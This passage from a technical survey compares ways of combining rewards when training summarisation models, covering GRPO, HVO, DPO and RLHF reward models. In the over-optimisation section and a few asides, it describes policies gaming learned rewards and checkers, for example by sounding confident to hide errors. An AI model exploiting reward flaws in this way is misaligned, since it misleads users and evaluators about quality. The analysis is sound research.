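*SURF* (2026) scores summaries of Reddit posts with a weighted sum of two rewards, one for quality and one from a detector of faithful summaries. It aims to adjust the weight so that the resulting models are evenly spaced along the range of best compromises between the two.

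### Equal weights with unequal influence

In GRPO, the weights that developers set can differ greatly from the influence that each reward has. The program adds the rewards first and then standardises the total within the group of summaries. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation of the advantage with reward *i* is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

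Suppose a reward adds entailment and overlap scores with equal weight, and the two scores are uncorrelated within a group of summaries. If entailment has a standard deviation of 0.4 and overlap has a standard deviation of 0.02, their correlations with the total reward are 0.999 and 0.05. Differences in overlap therefore have almost no effect on the total, despite the equal weights.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) standardises the rewards separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. But, as with GRPO's own standardisation, trivial differences in one reward can then count as much as large differences in another.

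### Rewarding the lowest score

Several recent experiments use the four scores from UniEval, a checker built from a T5 model and described in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The scores measure coherence, consistency (faithfulness to the source), fluency and relevance. UniEval answers a yes-or-no question about each quality, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For relevance, it compares the summary with the reference, so these rewards still depend partly on reference summaries.

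Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval on CNN/Daily Mail without human ratings. They used the reference summaries as good examples and a program to make bad ones, for instance by changing names and numbers. This again assumes that the source supports the reference. UniEval's consistency score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with human judgements on one benchmark, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-1. A version trained only for consistency reached 0.66 on another set of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 0.49 on XSum.

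*Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) used the lowest of the four scores, $\min_k r_k(x,y)$, as the reward and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

The scores all come from one model on one scale, so comparing them makes more sense than comparing ROUGE with entailment. But the comparison still treats a consistency score of 0.8 as exactly as bad as a fluency score of 0.8.

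Their other method works on gradients. Each score *k* has its own gradient $g_k$, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve that score. When two gradients point in partly opposite directions ($g_p \cdot g_q < 0$), the program removes the conflicting part:

$$g_p \leftarrow g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\, g_q$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients for two scores are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), which improves the second score but leaves the first unchanged. After projection, the gradients become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which sum to (0.5, 1.5). This step improves both scores, the second by as much as before.

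Projection helps only if some direction improves both scores. If the policy can only choose between A and B, the overlap gradient points towards A and the entailment gradient points in the opposite direction, towards B. Each projection then removes the whole gradient, so the policy stays the same as the anchor model.

Ryu and co-workers tested both methods on CNN/Daily Mail and on BillSum, a dataset of US bills with 18,900 training examples. For BART-large on BillSum, they also tried summing the four rewards and summing the four losses.

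| BillSum | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Summed rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Summed losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Projected gradients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

The summed rewards gave the best consistency but ruined fluency. This result is weak evidence of which summaries a sum rewards most, because the average score fell below that of imitation. The model would have scored higher on the sum before training, so the training must have gone wrong. In theory, adding rewards should have nearly the same effect as adding losses. The difference in their results may come from the KL penalty. In the projection method, each of the four rewards carries its own penalty.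 If the summed losses did too, while the summed reward had only one, then the summed reward's penalty was much weaker relative to its size.

The new methods scored less than 0.01 higher on average than summed losses on UniEval, which was also used as the reward. QuestEval, a separate metric, rose slightly on BillSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, it fell from 0.594 to about 0.555 for BART-base, even though UniEval's consistency score rose. QuestEval also measures whether the summary answers questions about the source, so the fall may reflect omissions. On BillSum, one BART model's summaries shrank from 73 tokens to fewer than 40, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.336 to about 0.28.

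Three experts in government documents rated summaries of ten bills. For how well the source supported the summaries, they gave BART 3.81 after imitation, 4.17 after training on the lowest score and 4.42 after training with projected gradients. Ratings for including the important content also rose. The sample is very small and the experts did not rate the models trained on sums, so the ratings are better evidence for reinforcement learning on these scores than for any particular way of combining them.

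### Multiplying the improvements

Projection requires a separate gradient for every reward and a comparison of every pair, which is expensive for a large model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, instead changed the formula that combines the scores before GRPO standardises them. Their method, hypervolume optimisation (HVO), multiplies the amounts by which a summary beats the worst one in its group. With the default weights, the reward for summary *i* is

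$$r_i = \prod_k \min\left(\epsilon,\; r_i^k - \min_j r_j^k + \delta\right)$$

The constant δ = 0.1 keeps a score of zero from making the whole product zero, and ε = 0.99 is an upper limit. With two scores, the product is the area of a rectangle, and with more it is a volume, hence the name.

If A, B and C form a group, with ROUGE-L and entailment as the two scores, the sum and the product lead to very different updates:

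| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.877 | 1.103 | 0.900 |
| Advantage | −0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| HVO reward | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.213 |
| Advantage | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

HVO would train the policy to write C and make the faithful summary B less probable. The ranking also depends on the other summaries in the group. Removing A raises the lowest entailment probability from 0.02 to C's 0.50. B then ranks above C, with a reward of 0.057 against 0.037.

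Song and co-workers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using UniEval's four scores as rewards. Because GRPO tended to produce ever shorter summaries, they added a length reward, $1/(1 + (x/16)^2)$, where *x* is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (source length divided by summary length) and the average ratio of the human-written summaries.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
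|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum: prompted only | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| BillSum: weighted sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| BillSum: HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: prompted only | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: weighted sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

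On BillSum, the weighted sum raised fluency by 0.092 but lowered consistency by 0.020. Its fixed weights allow this because a large enough gain in one reward can offset a loss in another. HVO avoided the loss, but it raised consistency by only 0.010.

HVO also reached a higher average score than the weighted sum, even though an equal-weight sum directly maximises that average. Its advantage therefore comes at least partly from more effective training rather than from a different definition of a good summary. Song and colleagues note that HVO's scores stayed more variable for longer during training, which may have let the policy explore more alternatives.

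As in the 2024 BillSum experiments, UniEval was both the reward and the evaluation metric, and here there were no human ratings. A policy that had learned to exploit UniEval's mistakes would have produced similar scores.

### Which words should the reward change?

GRPO gives every word of a summary the same advantage, whichever rule produced the reward. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAO*, concentrate the update on words that depend on the source. Their method can use any combination rule, and it works in four steps:

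1. A program hides half of the source's tokens at random and recalculates the probability of each word in the summary.
2. With *d* for the logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one, limited to a fixed range, the word's importance is $I = e^d - d - 1$.
3. The program multiplies each summary's advantage by its average importance, divided by the average over all summaries in the batch.
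4. Training changes the probabilities of only the 40% of words with the highest importance.

If hiding the text lowers the probability of "200" from 0.8 to 0.1, *d* is −2.08 and the importance is 1.20. If the probability of "the" falls from 0.90 to 0.85, its importance is only 0.002, so training will probably skip it.

Importance doesn't measure whether a word is true. A false number can depend heavily on the source, for instance when the model takes it from the wrong sentence, and the method then correctly directs the penalty to it. But if an addition such as "2016" comes entirely from the model's memory, its probability hardly changes when the source is hidden, so training may not discourage it even when the summary as a whole has a low reward.

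UniEval's four scores again served as both the rewards and the test, and the policy was the same Qwen2.5 model. On CNN/Daily Mail, the only dataset, TIAO averaged 0.960, compared with 0.943 for HVO and 0.922 for GRPO with a weighted sum. For consistency, TIAO scored 0.946, HVO 0.926 and GRPO 0.903. The HVO and GRPO figures are identical to those from 2025, so they probably come from the earlier paper rather than from new runs under the same conditions. The proportion of hidden text made little difference, with averages of 0.959 for 20% and 0.957 for 80%.

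### Combining scores without training

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, leave the model unchanged and combine two scores only to choose among finished summaries. The model writes 16 candidates and another 64 summaries that stand in for references. For each candidate *y*, an NLI-based metric *u* measures its average agreement with the 64 stand-ins $r_j$, and a checker scores its consistency with the source *x*:

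$$S(y) = 0.75\, Z\left(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} u(y, r_j)\right) + 0.25\, Z\big(\text{checker}(y, x)\big)$$

*Z* standardises each score, as *MO-GRPO* does, so this is another weighted sum. The consensus part is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the output that agrees best on average with what the model might have written. If most of the stand-ins give the number of lost jobs as 200, a candidate that gives it as 900 will score badly. But if the model has memorised a false detail and nearly always includes it, candidates that repeat the error will score better than those that don't.

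The results below are averages for BART, PEGASUS and T5. Selection used the checker FENICE. FIZZ, a similar checker that also splits a summary into small facts, was not used for selection.

| Selection by | CNN/DM: ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM: FIZZ | XSum: FIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.96 | 39.36 | 16.91 |
| Consistency | 40.52 | 55.83 | 28.84 |
| Consensus | 40.36 | 47.26 | 26.21 |
| Both | 40.60 | 52.44 | 27.79 |

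Selection improved the FIZZ score without lowering overlap, but selecting by consistency alone gave a higher FIZZ score than selecting by the combination. The combination scored higher on the NLI metric used to measure consensus, here applied to the real references. Each selection method therefore did best on the metric most similar to its own criterion.

The gains also depended on how the model produced its candidate summaries. The results in the table come from random sampling. With diverse beam search, which looks for several probable but different summaries, the combination lowered the FIZZ score on CNN/Daily Mail from 68.4 to 65.9.

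In this second setting, crowdworkers rated summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Factuality on a 1-to-5 scale averaged 4.87 for the combination, 4.79 without selection, 4.74 for consensus alone and 4.57 for the references. The combination's lead of 0.08 over the unselected summaries could easily be due to chance.

Developers can change the relative weight of the two scores without retraining, and the model cannot learn the checker's weaknesses. But each article requires 80 generated summaries and 1,024 comparisons between them.

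## Do learned preferences settle the conflict?

Developers can show people two summaries of the same source and ask which is better, instead of choosing a rule for combining rewards. They hope that people weigh truth, coverage and wording sensibly, and that a model trained on enough of these choices will learn to weigh them the same way. Overlap with a reference would then count only to the extent that it makes a summary better.

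### A reward learned from comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues tested this idea on the Reddit posts of TL;DR. They collected 64,832 comparisons, far more human judgements than the 2,500 ratings behind *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They then trained a reward model, a summariser with an extra output that gives a single number *r* for a source and a summary. If a person preferred summary $y_w$ to summary $y_l$, the loss is

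$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If $y_w$ scores 1 point higher, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The formula contains no definition of quality, so the reward model has to learn one from people's choices.

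The researchers then trained policies on this reward, with a KL penalty. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. For a policy with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over imitation training.

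The hired labelers also rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately. The policies beat the imitation-trained models on all three, most clearly on coverage. Learned preferences therefore improved faithfulness in this experiment, at least as the labelers judged it.

### Optimising the reward too hard

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise each score before people stopped liking the results. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from an imitation-trained model, kept the one with the highest score, and had people compare it with the reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by the learned reward, and its best result was much worse.

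Selecting the best of *N* samples is a mild form of optimisation. Its KL divergence from the original model is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 6.6 for 2,048 samples, compared with 18 for the smaller final policy. To test stronger optimisation, the researchers trained several policies on an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least. Learning the reward from people therefore delays this failure but doesn't prevent it.

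The reward models have some known weaknesses. When people edited summaries to improve them, the larger model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time if it was longer, the same rate as human judges. If the edited version was shorter, the model scored it higher 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. However, the larger model detected 97% of the summaries in which someone had swapped the roles of the people involved, an error that barely affects ROUGE-1.

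Gehrmann points out that Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward with ROUGE but not with existing metrics of meaning. Their experiment shows that learned preferences are a better target than word overlap, but not that they are better than a faithfulness checker.

### Do people give errors enough weight?

The labelers' instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, and accuracy came third, after essence and clarity. In one post, a bride-to-be worries that trying on wedding dresses will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble organising her bridesmaids. One summary covered both problems but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four of the seven labelers chose the inaccurate summary. Stiennon and colleagues picked this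 case to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often labelers accept an error. But a reward model trained on the majority's choice would learn to accept the error in this case.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a regression to estimate how much different kinds of error lower people's ratings of a text. The study covered 900 texts, written by four language models or taken from existing references, for three tasks: summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error. A separate group, which had not seen the list, rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the input (unfaithfulness) had much smaller effects.

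Small weights could mean that people don't mind errors or that they don't notice them. A second experiment supports the latter. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound either uncertain or authoritative, then carefully checked the outputs themselves and compared the error rates they found with those the crowdworkers reported.

| Instruction | Inconsistent: crowd | Inconsistent: researchers | Factually wrong: crowd | Factually wrong: researchers |
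|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts per instruction, so the differences within their own columns may be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups for authoritative texts is too large to be explained that way. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). A policy trained on such ratings could earn more reward by sounding confident, which would also hide its mistakes.

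This objection applies less to Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the least reliable. They reviewed 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/Daily Mail article to its reference summary, and found that ten of the references contained information not in the article. These labelers did penalise unsupported content. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained, well-paid annotators would reduce the bias, but such judgements are expensive, as the comparisons for TL;DR took thousands of hours.

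### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a summary's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

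$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term *c*(*x*) depends only on the source, so it cancels when one summary's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

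At the start of training, the policy equals the anchor model and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the policy doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it also falls if both summaries become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

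DPO doesn't need preferences from people. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs of summaries by how the model had produced them. The preferred summary came from beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial summaries in parallel and keeps the best. The rejected one came from random sampling. Earlier research had found that beam search produces more faithful summaries on average.

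They compared this method with training on human preferences, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR. The methods in the last two rows used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

| Training | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.2 | 26.7 |
| DPO, beam search preferred | 91.6 | 26.1 |
| DPO, human preferences | 88.1 | 27.2 |
| PPO, human preferences | 83.1 | 23.6 |

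Both methods that used human preferences lowered AlignScore, PPO by six points and DPO by one. Both used preferences from the same dataset, so the preferences alone cannot explain most of PPO's drop. The strength of the optimisation probably matters too.

The beam-search rule is crude. For GPT-J, the rejected summaries were sampled at a temperature of 5, which made word choice so random that their AlignScore averaged only 25. The model mostly learned to avoid very bad text. When Choi and colleagues instead took the rejected summary from greedy decoding, which often gives nearly the same sentence as beam search, training ruined the model, with AlignScore falling to 52 and ROUGE-L to 0.9. When two summaries share most of their words, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one. Repeating the training for several rounds with the original temperature-5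 pairs made the summaries more faithful but also more extractive.

Overall preferences were less clear. GPT-3.5 chose the beam-search policy's summaries over those of the human-preference DPO model 47% of the time. Human judges compared 100 pairs of summaries, selected because AlignScore accepted only one summary in each pair. They chose the beam-search policy's summary in 51 pairs and the summary that AlignScore accepted in 69.

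### Pairs on which two checkers agree

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) kept DPO but replaced the beam-search rule with checkers. Their method, described in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, needs only source documents:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of a source, either the two best results of beam search or one from beam search and one from greedy decoding.
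2. Two checkers score both summaries. SBERTScore finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, and SummaC estimates entailment.
3. The program keeps the pair only if both checkers prefer the same summary. This removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

Using only which summary each checker prefers avoids adding scores on different scales. Comparing similar summaries also makes the label less likely to depend on style or length.

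BART and GPT-J had first been trained on the reference summaries. The LLaMA and DeepSeek models had not, and were only instructed to summarise the text in one sentence. AlignScore was not used to label the pairs.

| | XSum: AlignScore | XSum: ROUGE-L | TL;DR: AlignScore | TL;DR: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 25.8 → 22.4 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 26.8 → 22.3 |
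| LLaMA | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 15.6 → 15.1 |
| DeepSeek | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 89.1 → 90.9 | 15.8 → 15.1 |

Before this training, BART led LLaMA on XSum by 17 points on ROUGE-L but trailed it by 24 on AlignScore. This would be expected if BART had learned from the references both to use their wording and to add unsupported details, as they do. Training on the pairs closed most of the AlignScore gap, and BART's ROUGE-L was still nearly twice LLaMA's. Most of BART's overlap with the references was therefore compatible with a high faithfulness score.

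The results depended on how the preference pairs were labelled. When each pair contained a beam-search summary and a greedy one, always preferring the beam-search summary reduced BART's AlignScore on XSum to 36.3, while using labels from the two checkers raised it to 86.1. Discarding the pairs on which the checkers disagreed helped in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, but not for BART or GPT-J on TL;DR.

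The gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each model, Ye and colleagues reported whichever of the two types of pair gave the better faithfulness result. AlignScore and SummaC both rely on entailment, so they may share mistakes. SummaC has favoured copying in other studies, and Ye and colleagues did not report how much their summaries copied.

Training on general human preferences had the opposite effect on TL;DR. AlignScore fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for LLaMA. The GPT-J result doesn't independently confirm the one from Choi and colleagues, because both groups tested the same published model. For LLaMA, ROUGE-L rose from 15.6 to 18.3 as AlignScore fell, so the training moved its summaries closer to the references and slightly further from the source.

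### Why did a judge prefer the less faithful summaries?

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the overall quality of summaries for 500 documents from each dataset. The table shows how often it chose the summary from the model trained on checker preferences.

| | Learned from references first | XSum: against starting model | TL;DR: against starting model | TL;DR: against human-preference model |
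|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | yes | 51.4% | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | yes | 44.2% | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| LLaMA | no | 42.0% | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek | no | 39.0% | 40.8% | – |

The judge preferred the starting model in seven of eight comparisons, although two of the seven are within the margin of error of about four points. It also preferred the human-preference models in every comparison. For BART, it chose their summaries about 60% of the time, even though their average AlignScore was 21 points lower.

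One of the two explanations Ye and colleagues offer is that the starting models had trained directly on human-written references, which may have made their summaries more fluent or informative. Their own results contradict this, because the starting versions of LLaMA and DeepSeek won by the largest margins without any such training on these datasets. If learning from references were the reason, BART and GPT-J should have lost the most from the new training.

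The other explanation is that the judge preferred more detailed summaries. Its stated reasons often included the preferred summary's greater detail, and Ye and colleagues conclude that their models leave details out to avoid errors. This explanation fits all four models and the results of Roit and colleagues, whose policy most often satisfied an entailment classifier by dropping a detail. But a language model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what determined its choice, and Ye and colleagues did not measure completeness.

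They call the extra details excessive, but this is doubtful. The judge's instructions were to prefer summaries "without including unimportant or irrelevant details", so the judge presumably treated many of the details as useful. The instructions included faithfulness only as a way to choose between two poor summaries. A judge with these instructions can easily overlook a fluent false statement, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

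Larger gains in faithfulness did not bring larger losses in overall preference. BART gained 25 points of AlignScore on XSum and did no worse with the judge, while LLaMA gained fewer than three and lost 58% of the comparisons. A model that invents many details can apparently become much more faithful without losing much that readers value, but the same training may remove true details from the summaries of a model that is already mostly faithful.

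### Ranking more than two summaries

A pair of summaries shows only which is better. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, had a model write several candidates for each source and ranked them all with one metric. If candidate *i* ranks above candidate *j*, the pair adds this amount to the loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

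Here *f*(*S*) is essentially the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. The loss is zero only if the better candidate is more probable by a margin that grows with the distance between their ranks. The full loss also includes the usual imitation term.

Chern and colleagues trained BART on CNN/Daily Mail and PEGASUS on XSum, using only 1,000 examples from each dataset. They ranked candidate summaries by ROUGE, DAE, or BARTScore, which here is the probability that a separate BART model assigns to the summary given the source. An expert then rated 100 summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and 200 from XSum.

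| Ranking by | ROUGE-1 | Fully supported | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE | 45.8 | 76% | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: BARTScore | 41.1 | 99% | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: DAE | 42.2 | 99% | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| XSum: ROUGE | 47.3 | 38% | 3.52 | 3.25 |
| XSum: BARTScore | 41.9 | 51% | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| XSum: DAE | 44.4 | 50% | 3.62 | 3.29 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of overlap and faithfulness as training targets with the same model and method. Ranking by a checker lowered ROUGE-1 by three to six points and made many more summaries fully faithful. On XSum, the checker-trained models' summaries were also at least as relevant, so the gain in faithfulness did not come from saying less of substance. On CNN/Daily Mail, relevance fell slightly. The 99% figure there may come largely from copying, since DAE's scores closely follow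 the amount of copying on that dataset, and Chern and colleagues did not measure copying. Even after training with a checker, about half of the XSum summaries contained something unsupported.

### Leaving the balance to the reader

A single ranking still fixes one balance between qualities for everyone. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained one model to follow a request for a complete, a concise or a balanced summary. They used the same kind of ranking loss, with scores from FineSurE, an evaluator that looks for the source's key facts in the summary. If $S_{com}$ is completeness and $S_{con}$ is conciseness, a request for completeness ranks the candidates by

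$$S_{com} + S_{con} + \delta\,(S_{com} - S_{con})$$

A request for conciseness reverses the sign of the last term, and a request for balance subtracts δ times the absolute difference between the two scores. Suppose three summaries score (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) for completeness and conciseness. Each pair sums to 1. With δ = 0.5, the summaries get 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 when the request is for completeness, and 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 when it is for balance. Two further loss terms reward the model's own summaries for high scores and for the requested balance.

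Five people compared summaries that the trained LLaMA model had written for different requests. The summaries in each pair had the same number of sentences, so neither could be more complete just by being longer in sentence count. On average, the judges' choices matched the requests 85% of the time. The ranking was less successful, as the median correlation between the probabilities the model assigned to a source's candidate summaries and their FineSurE scores rose only from 0 to 0.15.

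Liu and colleagues also applied the method to completeness and faithfulness, and training again made the model easier to steer towards the requested quality, according to automatic scores. However, a reader who sees that a summary is short and asks for a more complete one can't tell, without reading the source, how many false statements the new summary adds.
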